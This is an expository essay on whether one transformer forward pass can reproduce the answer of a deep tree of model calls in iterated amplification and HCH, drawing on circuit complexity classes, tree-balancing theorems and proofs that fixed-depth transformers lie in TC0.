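# Can one forward pass reproduce a deep tree of model calls? Serial depth and the limits of distillation

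## What does it mean to compress a tree of model calls into one forward pass?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that no person can answer, or even check, unaided. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the replies into an answer. The distillation step then trains the model to give the same answer directly, without splitting the question. With the improved model's help, the person can take on a harder question. After many rounds, the model has to produce in a single reply what would otherwise take a large tree of model calls.

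A language model computes its next word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is, but a tree of model calls can be as deep as its builders have the resources to run. Whether one forward pass can replace the tree is partly a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them. It also depends on what counts as replacing the tree.

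### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with a city choosing between two designs for its public transit system. The person in charge, H, could train a model, X, to copy H's verdicts, but those may be poor. H could instead wait to see how transit systems turn out, but each data point takes ten years. So H asks X smaller questions, such as which design is more useful to riders, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. H then decides how to weigh the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts. Amplify(X) is the system made up of H and several copies of X.

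In detail, H receives a question Q and writes a first subquestion Q₁. The model returns A₁ = X(Q₁). H reads it, writes the next subquestion, and continues for a fixed number of turns before writing a final answer A. The pair (Q, A) becomes a training example, and ordinary supervised learning adjusts X so that, given Q alone, it outputs A. Written as rounds, the update is

X(next) ≈ Amplify(X(current)).

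Christiano and colleagues in fact ran the consulting and the training at the same time and, to save H's time, also trained a second model to imitate H, but neither detail changes the logic.

At the start X answers at random, so Amplify(X) amounts to H working alone, and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. Soon X can estimate what it costs to maintain a fleet of trams. With that help H can give a slightly better figure for total cost. X learns to produce that figure directly, and H can then ask for total cost as a single subquestion. If H always asks three subquestions and every imitation is perfect, then after eleven rounds one reply from X matches the answer from a tree with eleven levels and 88,573 copies of H. Christiano and colleagues hope for a model that approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H", though their own experiments used toy algorithmic tasks with a scripted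 program in H's place.

Christiano calls the ideal behind this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with the same machine at hand. Expanding this definition gives a tree of questions in which every node is a copy of that person, who may consult further copies below. HCH involves no training and no imitation errors. It satisfies the equation HCH = Amplify(HCH), and a model X that imitated its own amplification perfectly would likewise satisfy X = Amplify(X). Real training falls short because the number of rounds is limited and imitation is imperfect. More data or better-chosen questions may fix some of that imperfection, but they would not fix a shortage of layers, since no setting of the weights would then give the right answers.

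### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to its next output token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what such networks can compute, describe the pass as follows. An input step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position in the text. The first layer then computes a new vector for every position, in two moves. The first move, attention, compares position i with itself and each earlier position j, turns the comparisons into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum

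yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a linear transformation of the vector at position j. (The full version has several such sums side by side and adds the old vector back in.) The second move passes the vector at each position through a small feed-forward network. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, with weights of its own, and so on up to the last layer. The vector at the final position then determines one token.

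Within a layer, all positions can go through these moves at the same time, but the layers must run in order because each works on the output of the one before. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the previous one, so a pass through L layers has a serial depth set by L. A longer question increases the parallel work in each layer without adding layers.

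Text generation gets around this limit by running the network repeatedly. Each new token is added to the end of the input, and the network runs again from the first layer. If the network produces the token F(w) from a text w, it produces the next token by applying F to w with F(w) appended. Later passes can also use vectors from earlier positions, but layer 6 takes in only what layer 5 put out, so those vectors can influence only higher layers. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a token. A model that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore build a chain of roughly T × L layers instead of L. This means that chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out and reads back, adds serial computation as well as changing how the answer is presented.

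The cleanest test of compression is therefore a yes-or-no question that the model must answer with its first token. A distilled model that replies with a paragraph gets an extra forward pass for each additional token, and it can use those passes to reason even if nobody intended it to.

### Size, depth and width

We can compare trees of calls with stacks of layers by treating both as circuits. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, with connections that run from the inputs to an output and never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its width is the number of gates at one level.

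Suppose we add eight numbers using gates that each add two numbers. We could keep a running total, adding one number at a time. This takes seven steps, and each step after the first needs the previous result. We could instead add the numbers in four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two sums, which takes three steps. Both circuits contain seven additions, so they have the same size, but the chain has depth seven and width one, while the balanced tree has depth three and a maximum width of four. For a million numbers, the chain takes 999,999 steps and the tree takes 20. The regrouping works because the total is the same however the sum is bracketed. Many procedures lack this property, and it can then be hard to tell whether a shallow version exists.

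Depth also depends on what counts as a gate. A gate that could add any number of inputs would sum them all in one step. Attention comes close to this because it sums over every available position in a single layer, so the theory of transformers relies on circuits whose gates take unlimited inputs.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists work with a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. "Constant depth" means the same number of levels for ten inputs as for ten million. Real models have a maximum input length, but Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* for letting n grow without limit, because the maximum keeps rising in practice and fixing it in theory would collapse many of the distinctions between classes of problem. That seems right as a defence of the method, but a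 result about growth does not by itself give the input length at which a particular model with a particular number of layers will start to fail.

### The classes of problem

Complexity classes group problems by the resources that suffice to solve them. "Polynomial" below means at most some fixed power of n, such as n³, rather than something like 2ⁿ.

| Class | Resources | A problem in the class |
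|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers; sorting |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows as log n, with gates that take at most two inputs | Finding the truth value of a bracketed formula of trues and falses |
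| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as log n | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of two-way links |
| P | A computer whose running time is polynomial | Finding the output of any given circuit on a given input |
| PSPACE | A computer whose memory is polynomial, with no limit on time | Deciding a formula that alternates "for every" and "there exists" |

Each class contains the one above it, given the usual assumption that a single simple program can generate the circuits for every n. TC0 matters most here because a transformer with a fixed number of layers and modest numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Researchers often treat TC0 as the class of "efficiently parallelizable" problems, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025).

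Only some of the containments in the table have been proved strict. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuits can compute majority, and PSPACE is strictly larger than L. It follows that P is strictly larger than L, strictly smaller than PSPACE, or both, but nobody knows which. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) lists every step from TC0 through NC1 and L to P as not proved strict, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still list whether TC0 equals P as an open problem in August 2026. Most researchers expect all these classes to differ; *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes TC0 ≠ NC1 as a common conjecture.

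A claim that one forward pass cannot solve some problem in P usually depends on an unstated assumption, such as that TC0 does not equal NC1. The hardest problems in PSPACE need no such assumption, because TC0 lies inside L and L is provably smaller than PSPACE.

Some of these questions may be settled soon. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, adds that the result does not automatically settle P versus NP.

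### What counts as matching the tree

The strictest standard is exact agreement, meaning that the model gives the same answer as the tree on every input of every length. Complexity classes apply directly to this standard because if a function lies outside TC0, no constant-depth method of polynomial size computes it, regardless of how the method was designed or trained.

Such a proof applies to the function, though, not to the tree that computes it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one after another takes 99 additions, but the formula 100 × 101 ÷ 2 gives the same total, 5,050, in two operations. A deep tree may likewise compute a function that a shallow computation could also produce, in which case exact agreement is possible. Christiano and colleagues expected their models to depart from the tree in this way. In their account, training discards the decomposition, and the trained model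 may use heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the pieces separately.

Under a looser standard, the model only has to agree with the tree on most of the questions it meets in use. Formally, for a fixed distribution D of questions and some small ε, the model must agree with the tree with probability at least 1 − ε on a question drawn from D. This is closer to the aim of distillation, since the training questions come from such a distribution. A shallow network that provably fails on some inputs could still meet this standard, because those inputs may be rare. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate its worst-case results to the behavior of trained models.

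Christiano and colleagues point out that D has to cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, because the model serves as its own assistant in the next round. An average over D can still hide where the errors fall. A model might agree with the tree on 99 out of 100 transit comparisons by relying on familiar features, but be wrong about the one city with an unusual layout, whose planners would most have wanted the full analysis.

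Another standard is to require only that the model's answers be as good as the tree's, even if they differ and are reached another way. A model with detailed knowledge of several hundred transit systems might choose a design as good as the tree's without ever estimating a maintenance budget. This standard is easier to meet with a limited number of layers, but harder to verify. In Go, the result of the game provides an outside measure of quality. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack such a measure, and Christiano and colleagues say that for these tasks, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H combines the subanswers. Without some other way to judge quality, the obvious way to check whether the model's answer is as good as the tree's is to run the tree and compare the two, which is again a test of agreement.

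As the tree gets deeper and the number of layers stays the same, can a single forward pass still match the tree's answer on every question, match it on most questions that come up in use, or only give answers that are as good as the tree's?

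## How many steps in a question tree must happen one after another?

A question tree can have many nodes but few levels. Suppose H splits a question into 10 subquestions, each copy of H that receives one does the same, and this continues for six levels below the root. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. The number of steps that must happen one after another depends on whether H needs to see one answer before asking the next question.

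In one act, a copy of H reads what has arrived and then writes either subquestions or an answer. S(d) is the length of the longest chain of acts that must happen one after another in a tree with d levels below its root. A copy at the bottom just answers, so S(0) = 1. If H writes all ten subquestions at once, it acts twice, once to ask and once to combine the replies, and the ten branches run in parallel. So S(d) = 2 + S(d−1), and S(6) = 13. If each subquestion has to wait for the previous answer, H acts eleven times and the branches run one after another. Then S(d) = 11 + 10 S(d−1), which gives S(1) = 21, S(2) = 221 and S(6) = 2,222,221.

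Extra workers speed up only one of the two trees, even though both have the same nodes. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a computation with q operations, whose longest chain of dependent operations has length t, takes at most t + (q − t)/p steps on p processors. When H asks everything at once, the tree has 1,222,222 acts, and a thousand copies of H working in parallel could finish in about 1,235 steps. When H waits for each answer before asking the next question, every act lies on a single chain, so a thousand copies take as long as one.

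Iterated amplification as published uses the slow arrangement, since H reads A₁ before writing Q₂. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage because many tasks may be hard to parallelize, which hampers teams of people, but copies of X can take turns. Taking turns helps while the tree is generating training data, but the distilled model still has a fixed number of layers.

One of their test tasks shows why H would wait for one answer before asking the next question. The task gives a permutation σ, a rule for rearranging 64 items, and asks where item x ends up after 2k applications. H first asks for y = σᵏ(x) and then for σᵏ(y), and cannot write the second question without the answer to the first.

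### Asking every follow-up in advance

H can avoid the wait by preparing follow-up questions for every possible answer. Suppose H normally asks three yes-or-no subquestions in succession. The second has two possible versions, depending on the first answer, and the third has four, depending on the first two. H can send all 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions at once and ignore the four that don't apply.

The eleven-level tree in the transit example had three subquestions per copy and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies at the bottom. With seven subquestions per copy, it has 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 copies at the bottom, but the longest chain falls from 177,145 acts to 21. The increase in size is large, though still polynomial, because an evenly branching tree with N leaves grows to about N^1.77 leaves, however many levels it has.

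The number of possible subquestions grows exponentially with the length of the answers. If an answer has b bits, the second subquestion has up to 2ᵇ versions and the third up to 2²ᵇ. With ten-bit answers, three subquestions become as many as 1,049,601. At 100 bits, or about twelve characters of stored text, the second subquestion can have more than 10³⁰ versions. H can still save time where many answers lead to the same follow-up. For example, if all that matters about a maintenance estimate is whether it exceeds the budget, the useful part of the answer is one bit. H could also prepare only for the likeliest answers, and would then agree with the patient version on most questions but not all.

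### Balancing a lopsided tree

All these figures describe procedures. The depth of a function is the smallest depth of any polynomial-size circuits that compute it, and a particular tree gives only an upper bound on that. (The limit on size matters, because a circuit of exponential size could compare the input with a list of every possible input at once.)

For one large family of trees, mathematicians have proved that a shortcut always exists. These are the trees that amount to formulas, in which each intermediate result feeds into exactly one later step. Take the expression

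a₁ + b₁(a₂ + b₂(a₃ + b₃(a₄ + …))).

The obvious method starts from the innermost bracket and works outwards, one bracket at a time. But each bracket turns whatever value x comes from inside it into a + bx, and two brackets in a row do the same kind of thing:

a₁ + b₁(a₂ + b₂x) = (a₁ + b₁a₂) + (b₁b₂)x.

So we can merge neighbouring brackets in pairs before we know x, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the number of brackets.

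Brent extended this to every expression built from addition, multiplication and division. In an expression with n variables and constants, his method finds a part X that contains at least half of them but whose two operands each contain at most half. Replacing X with an unknown x leaves a remainder about half the original size. This remainder has the form (Ax + B)/(Cx + D), where A, B, C and D don't depend on x. Some processors can therefore compute these four coefficients while others compute X, and a few more operations combine the results. Each halving adds four steps, for a total of about 4 log₂ n. A lopsided expression with a million variables and constants could take 999,999 steps as written, but Brent's bounds reduce this to at most 79 steps, with fewer than ten million operations.

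In a true-or-false formula, the unknown x has only two possible values, so a circuit can evaluate the rest of the formula for both and then pick the right result. This is the trick of preparing every follow-up, and choosing the cuts well limits the extra computation. According to Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990) in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*, Spira showed in 1971 that every such formula of size n has an equivalent with depth proportional to log n and size at most proportional to n².

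*A universal tree balancing theorem* (Ganardi and Lohrey, 2017) extends this method beyond arithmetic and logic by separating the part that works for any tree from the part that depends on what the nodes do. Any tree can be cut into subtrees and "contexts", which are subtrees with a hole where a value will arrive later, so that the pieces fit back together in a logarithmic number of rounds. TC0 circuits can find the cuts. The second part is harder because it needs a compact description of what a context will do with any value that arrives. In the bracket example, the two numbers a and b were enough. For an arbitrary operation, the shortest description may be a table with one entry for each possible value.

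Proving that a shallow equivalent exists is different from finding it. The early balancing methods seemed to need depth of order log² n to rearrange the formula. *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (Buss, 1987) avoided this extra depth with a procedure that takes any true-or-false formula as input and evaluates it in alternating logarithmic time, which is equivalent to NC1. The problem is also complete for NC1, which means that every problem in the class reduces to it by a very simple translation. Constant depth would therefore suffice only if TC0 equals NC1, which most researchers doubt.

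Circuits of logarithmic depth can therefore find the answer at the root of a question tree if the tree has polynomial size, every answer comes from a small fixed set, and each copy of H combines a fixed number of answers by a simple rule. This holds for a tree of any shape, even a single long chain of dependent steps. But Buss's procedure takes the whole formula as input, so the questions must be available from the start. If H bases each question on earlier results, writing out the tree may itself take a long chain of steps.

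### Long messages and complex nodes

A chain of questions with one-bit answers can run any computer program. The first question contains the program's starting memory. H works out the memory after one step and passes it to the next copy, who does the same. The last copy answers "accept" or "reject", and every copy above repeats that answer. For a program that runs in polynomial time, the chain has polynomially many nodes, and each copy's work is trivial. Balancing does not apply to such chains, because each question carries a long message that depends on all the work before it. If it did, every problem in P would be in NC1.

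Long answers are a problem even when the tree is known in advance. A table describing a context has one entry for each possible answer, so answers of ℓ bits require 2^ℓ entries. *Pebbles and Branching Programs for Tree Evaluation* (2010) studies this case through a problem in which each internal node of a balanced tree has its own table. The table takes numbers between 1 and k from the node's children and returns a number in the same range. The task is to find the number at the root. For any fixed k the problem is in NC1, but nobody knows whether it still is when k grows with the tree.

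Most work on tree evaluation concerns memory, but the results also bear on depth. NC1 lies inside L, so a proof that tree evaluation needs more than logarithmic memory would also show that it needs more than logarithmic depth. Cook and Mertz found a method that needs only about log n × log log n bits, as *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) recounts. The natural method works up from the leaves and keeps about log n intermediate answers of log n bits each, so it uses on the order of log² n bits. Complexity theorists had proposed the problem as a way to separate P from L, which would have followed if the natural method were roughly the best possible.

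Their method does not run in polynomial time. The 2026 paper gives one that does, using a logarithmic amount of ordinary memory and slightly more "catalytic" memory, which is already full of other data that the program must restore when it finishes. These results do not settle whether tree evaluation is in L or in NC1, but they are a good reason to doubt that a function needs a lot of memory just because the obvious way to evaluate its tree does.

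A node can also be hard work in itself. Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson conjectured that in this case the depths add up. If a function f combines several answers, and each answer comes from applying another function g to separate inputs, then the minimum depth of the combination should be close to the minimum depth of f plus that of g. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains what would follow. Almost every function of k true-or-false inputs needs depth of at least k/2. Pick one such function and build a tree in which every node applies it to k answers from below, with k/log k levels in all. The tree has n leaves, where log n works out to k. If the depths add, evaluating it takes depth of about

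(k/log k) × (k/2) = k²/(2 log k),

which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

In that tree every answer is a single bit, and H can ask all the subquestions at once. The complexity of the nodes alone would force the levels to run one after another, from the bottom up. In 2023 the conjecture was "still wide open", and *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024) lists proofs only for special cases, many of which replace one or both functions with a simpler stand-in or restrict the kind of circuit. Nobody can yet prove in general that a tree of difficult steps cannot be flattened into fewer sequential steps, though it seems obvious.

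### Shared subanswers

The balancing theorem does not apply when branches share answers, even if messages are short and nodes are simple. Another test task from Christiano and colleagues provides a table for a function f, which takes two numbers from 1 to 8 and returns a third. It also provides a list of 64 definitions, such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z). To find x, H looks up its definition, asks for y and z, and looks up f(y, z) in the table. Several later definitions may use the same y.

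In the experiment, the first eight variables had fixed values and each later one drew on two earlier variables at random. If each of the 56 later variables instead used the one just before it twice, the tree for the last variable would have 2⁵⁶ leaves, or about 72 quadrillion, but only 57 distinct questions. This case is easy to shorten because every step applies the same function to a single value, but most lists have no such regularity. Christiano and colleagues note that running their decompositions directly as recursive programs is inefficient for all five of their tasks.

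A list of definitions that reuse earlier results is a circuit rather than a formula. Finding the output of an arbitrary circuit is called the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. If the list can be any length, the definitions task includes every case of this problem, because f can stand for NAND, which returns false only when both inputs are true, and every Boolean circuit can be built from NAND alone. Buss and colleagues point out that formula evaluation is the same problem restricted to circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. Logarithmic depth is enough for formulas, but even depth of order log² n or log³ n is enough for arbitrary circuits only if every problem in P can be parallelized to that degree, which few researchers believe.

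Circuits can still be balanced in a weaker sense. For a wide range of operations, *Balancing Straight-Line Programs* (2019) shows how to turn a circuit into an equivalent one of about the same size, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the original circuit's unfolded size. The unfolded size is the number of nodes after every shared result has been copied separately for each use. This number can be exponential in the size of the circuit, in which case its logarithm is no smaller than the original depth.

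HCH is formally a tree, in which separate copies answer a repeated question separately. But the distilled model X gives the same answer to a question wherever it comes up, so X has to learn the circuit's function. This sometimes helps, as in the permutation task. There are only 64 distinct questions for each power of σ, and a wide enough network can answer all of them together by repeated doubling, even though preparing for all 64 values of y seems to multiply the tree by a huge factor at every level.

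### Exponentially large trees

HCH has no built-in limit on depth, so a polynomial-size tree is a small part of what it allows. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked how hard a problem HCH could solve if everything went perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models H as an algorithm that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. It places no limit on the power of the trained model, and H can consult the model during training, spending time only on writing the question and reading the answer. A training method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which any perfectly trained model always answers correctly. Training a model simply to imitate H accesses only P.

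The first proof concerns "weak" HCH, in which questions and answers are ordinary text. It uses the program-running chain described above, with the contents of memory written into each question. The text must be short enough for H to read, so the program can use only polynomial memory, but it can run for exponentially many steps. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

The chain is exponentially long because of this strategy, not because the problem is in PSPACE. To decide a formula that alternates "for every" and "there exists", H could set the first variable to true in one subquestion and to false in another, ask both at once, and combine the replies, with each subquestion treating the next variable the same way. With 30 variables, the tree has over a billion leaves, but its longest chain is only 61 acts. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a formula, so polynomial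 serial depth is enough for all of them if the tree can be exponentially large.

A few days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extended the result to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. An exponential-time program may use more memory than a question can hold, so instead of passing the whole memory along, H asks what state the program was in at step i, or which symbol was j places from its reading head at that step. Each answer follows from at most three answers about step i − 1. The numbers i and j may be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits. A commenter on the first post had sketched much the same argument, and Hubinger agreed that he had understated what amplification could do.

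Sharing answers between identical calls greatly reduces the number of questions in this construction. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps, the tree contains something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ calls, but only about two million distinct questions. The long chain seems unavoidable. A computer with polynomial memory can evaluate any tree with polynomially many levels by exploring one branch at a time, so such trees cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Unless PSPACE and EXP are equal, weak HCH therefore needs more than polynomially many levels to reach all of EXP.

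In "strong" HCH, messages may contain pointers to text of any length, which may contain further pointers. H can then store the program's memory as linked pieces and read only the few needed for the next step. This removes the limit on memory, and Hubinger concludes that strong HCH can solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some program solves in finite time.

Weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, which is provably larger than TC0. So no network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and modest precision can match it on every question under every strategy H might use.

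Commenters on the first post doubted that we can learn much about real systems from the proofs. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the perfectly trained model in the proofs, and safety arguments that assume such a model would not cover the one we actually get. A reply accepted most of this but concluded only that alignment schemes need guarantees that hold short of perfect training. Another commenter objected to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm, since people can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Someone in the same thread complained that the proofs make H simulate a computer step by step, which is not how anyone expects amplification to work. Hubinger himself described the proofs as something like analogies that help us judge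 how powerful each proposal is in theory.

A more practical limit is that training adds at most one level to the tree per round, so the chains in these proofs would take exponentially many rounds to build.

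## What can a fixed-depth transformer not compute in one pass?

One forward pass provably cannot solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, but nobody knows how to solve them with a tree of practical size either. Trees of that size, with simple work at each node, solve problems in P. The question for distillation is therefore which problems in P need more serial steps than one pass can perform.

The main theorem, from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is that a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC0 in one pass. Log precision means that every number in the network carries at most c log n bits when the input has n tokens, for some fixed c. This is a small number of bits, since the logarithm of a million is about 20. It is enough for the vector at one position to point to another position, but not to hold a copy of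 a long input, so the network has to spread its work over many positions.

### Turning layers into circuits

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit whose depth does not grow with n. For most parts, this circuit can be a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each input. NOT gates supply the negated bits, each AND gate outputs 1 only for its own input, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. The circuit has depth 3 and may be enormous (comparing two 20-bit vectors takes about a trillion AND gates), but its size is polynomial in n.

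The n numbers summed in attention together contain too many bits for a lookup table, so the circuit needs gates that count. Each number has the form m × 2ᵉ, and with log precision the exponent e is at most polynomial in n, so the circuit can write each one as a whole number with polynomially many digits. By a known result, TC0 circuits can add n such numbers. The circuit then cuts the total back to the original precision. We call the depth of this summing circuit s.

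One layer now takes five steps, which the circuit carries out for all positions at once:

1. Compare position i with each position j to get a score (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores (depth s).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the vector at j (depth 3).
4. Add up the results (depth s).
5. Pass the sum, with the old vector, through the feed-forward block (depth 3).

The embedding at the start adds another 3 levels, so a transformer with k layers becomes a circuit of depth

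3 + (9 + 2s)k.

For 100 layers this is 903 + 200s, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

The proof depends on few details of real transformers. The scoring function and the feed-forward block can be any functions of log n bits that a program can compute in log n memory, so changing the activation function within these limits would not avoid the bound. Engineers chose the transformer because it can process all positions in parallel, which makes training on huge datasets feasible. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture may have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

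### What "uniform" means

Without some restriction, a circuit family can have answers built into its circuits for different input lengths. For example, no program can decide for every n whether the nth computer program ever halts. But if n is given as a string of n ones, there is only one input of each length, so for every length there is a circuit that outputs the right bit, even though nobody could find them all. Uniformity rules this out by requiring one simple program to generate all the circuits. In the original theorem, that program takes n and writes out the circuit for inputs of length n, using only about log n memory.

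*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) tightened this condition by showing that a program can answer any question about a single gate or connection in time proportional to log n. Such circuits solve exactly the problems that can be expressed in a logic whose sentences can use "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions". One consequence is that a whole forward pass reduces to a single division. The transformer's answer is one particular bit of the quotient of two whole numbers, both easy to define from the input.

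### Precision and types of attention

The bound depends on how many positions each position can attend to. Under hard attention, each position attends to only one, and earlier work placed such transformers in AC0, which does not contain majority. Under saturated attention, a position attends equally to all positions that tie for the highest score. This lets it average and therefore count, which raises the bound to TC0. The proof above covers ordinary softmax attention, in which every position gets some weight.

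More precision does not raise the bound any further. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits. Transformers with saturated attention stay in TC0 even with exact arithmetic, provided that the weights are fractions and the network has no layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector). Each number is stored as a whole-number numerator and denominator. Adding n fractions can make them about n times as long, so after k layers they can have on the order of nᵏ times as many bits as at the start, which is still polynomial. Chiang concedes that nobody would compute with such precision.

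Less precision can lower the bound. To spread attention evenly over n positions, a head must give each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough if the number of bits is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate in their paper on logic that this happens beyond about 2¹³⁴ tokens for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and beyond 2²⁶ (67 million) for the standard 16-bit format. An 8-bit format reaches the limit at about 2,048 tokens.

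*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits lie in AC0 if they round after every addition. The running total can then take only a fixed number of values. Adding the same number to two different totals never reverses their order, so the total cannot cycle through values like a counter that wraps round. On long enough inputs, such a transformer cannot compute whether the number of ones is odd or even.

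Li and colleagues also found a gap in the usual argument for TC0. Earlier proofs assume that all n numbers are added exactly and rounded once at the end, but real hardware rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the result.

| Attention | Numbers | When the network rounds sums | Upper bound on one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | Exact fractions | Never | TC0 |
| Softmax | Up to polynomially many bits | Once, after adding everything | TC0 |
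| Softmax | About log n bits, no exponent | After every addition | TC0 |
| Softmax | About log n bits, with an exponent | After every addition | Not known |
| Softmax | A fixed number of bits | After every addition | AC0 |

The unknown case is the closest to practice. But to get beyond TC0 this way, a transformer would have to extract useful serial computation from the order in which its rounding errors accumulate. It seems unlikely that training would produce such a method, or that the method would still work on different hardware.

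### Multiplying permutations of five objects

The standard example of a problem that one pass probably cannot solve is finding the product of a list of n permutations of five objects, meaning the combined effect of applying them in order. This resembles a chain of questions in which each copy of H makes a small change to a small piece of information and passes it on.

Suppose that permutation A moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and likewise 2 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 5 and 5 → 1. Permutation B moves 1 → 3, 3 → 5, 5 → 4, 4 → 2 and 2 → 1. We apply A, then B, then undo A, then undo B, and follow each object:

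| Starting place | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The product moves 1 → 3, 3 → 2, 2 → 5, 5 → 4 and 4 → 1, so no object ends up where it started. This happens only because the order of A and B matters. Otherwise, A and B would each cancel with their inverse.

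The same four steps can compute "p and q" for two statements p and q. We include A and the step that undoes it only if p is true, and B and the step that undoes it only if q is true. If either statement is false, any permutation we apply is then undone, so the objects move only if both are true. To compute "not p", we take a list that computes p and add a permutation that reverses the movement the list causes when p is true. The objects now stay in place when p is true and move when p is false.

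We can nest these constructions. The product in the table is a single cycle through all five places, like A and B, and renaming the places turns any such cycle into any other. So we can replace A and B with lists that compute more complicated statements. Each level of "and" makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth D needs at most 4ᴰ permutations, or about a million at depth 10. If D is c log₂ n, this bound is n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. Each entry in the final list depends on just one input bit, so writing out the list takes almost no work.

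Barrington used this idea in 1986 to prove that multiplying permutations of five objects is complete for NC1. The product is in NC1 because we can multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, as with nested brackets. With four or fewer objects, the idea fails after a few levels of nesting, and TC0 circuits can compute the products.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply lists of permutations of five elements at every length in one pass. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task with freshly generated lists. Without written reasoning steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Training the network to also predict the running product at every position did not help. With the same extra training, shallow transformers could add moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7,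 which is a task in TC0. The contrast fits the theory, though a network can also fail to learn something it has enough layers to compute.

This problem would be no easier if the network only had to be right on most inputs. We can turn any list into a completely random one by inserting a random permutation after each entry and its inverse before the next entry, then merging each entry with its new neighbours. The product stays the same except for the last random permutation, which we know and can remove. A network that was right on 90% of random lists could therefore solve any list if we scrambled that list several times and took the most common answer. The scrambling and the vote need only constant depth. So if TC0 differs from NC1 even when designers may choose a separate circuit for each length, a fixed number of layers cannot reach 90% on long random lists.

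### Which limits are proved

Multiplying permutations in one pass is impossible for a fixed-depth transformer only if TC0 differs from NC1. Other problems are complete for larger classes, so ruling them out requires only a weaker assumption.

| Problem | Complete for | One pass fails on long inputs if |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying permutations of five objects; evaluating a true-or-false formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
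| Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of two-way links | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Evaluating a circuit; deciding whether a set of if-then rules and prohibitions is consistent | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

Because each class contains the one above it, TC0 ≠ NC1 would imply all the other inequalities. The reverse does not hold, so even if someone found TC0 circuits for permutation products, evaluating circuits might still be impossible in one pass.

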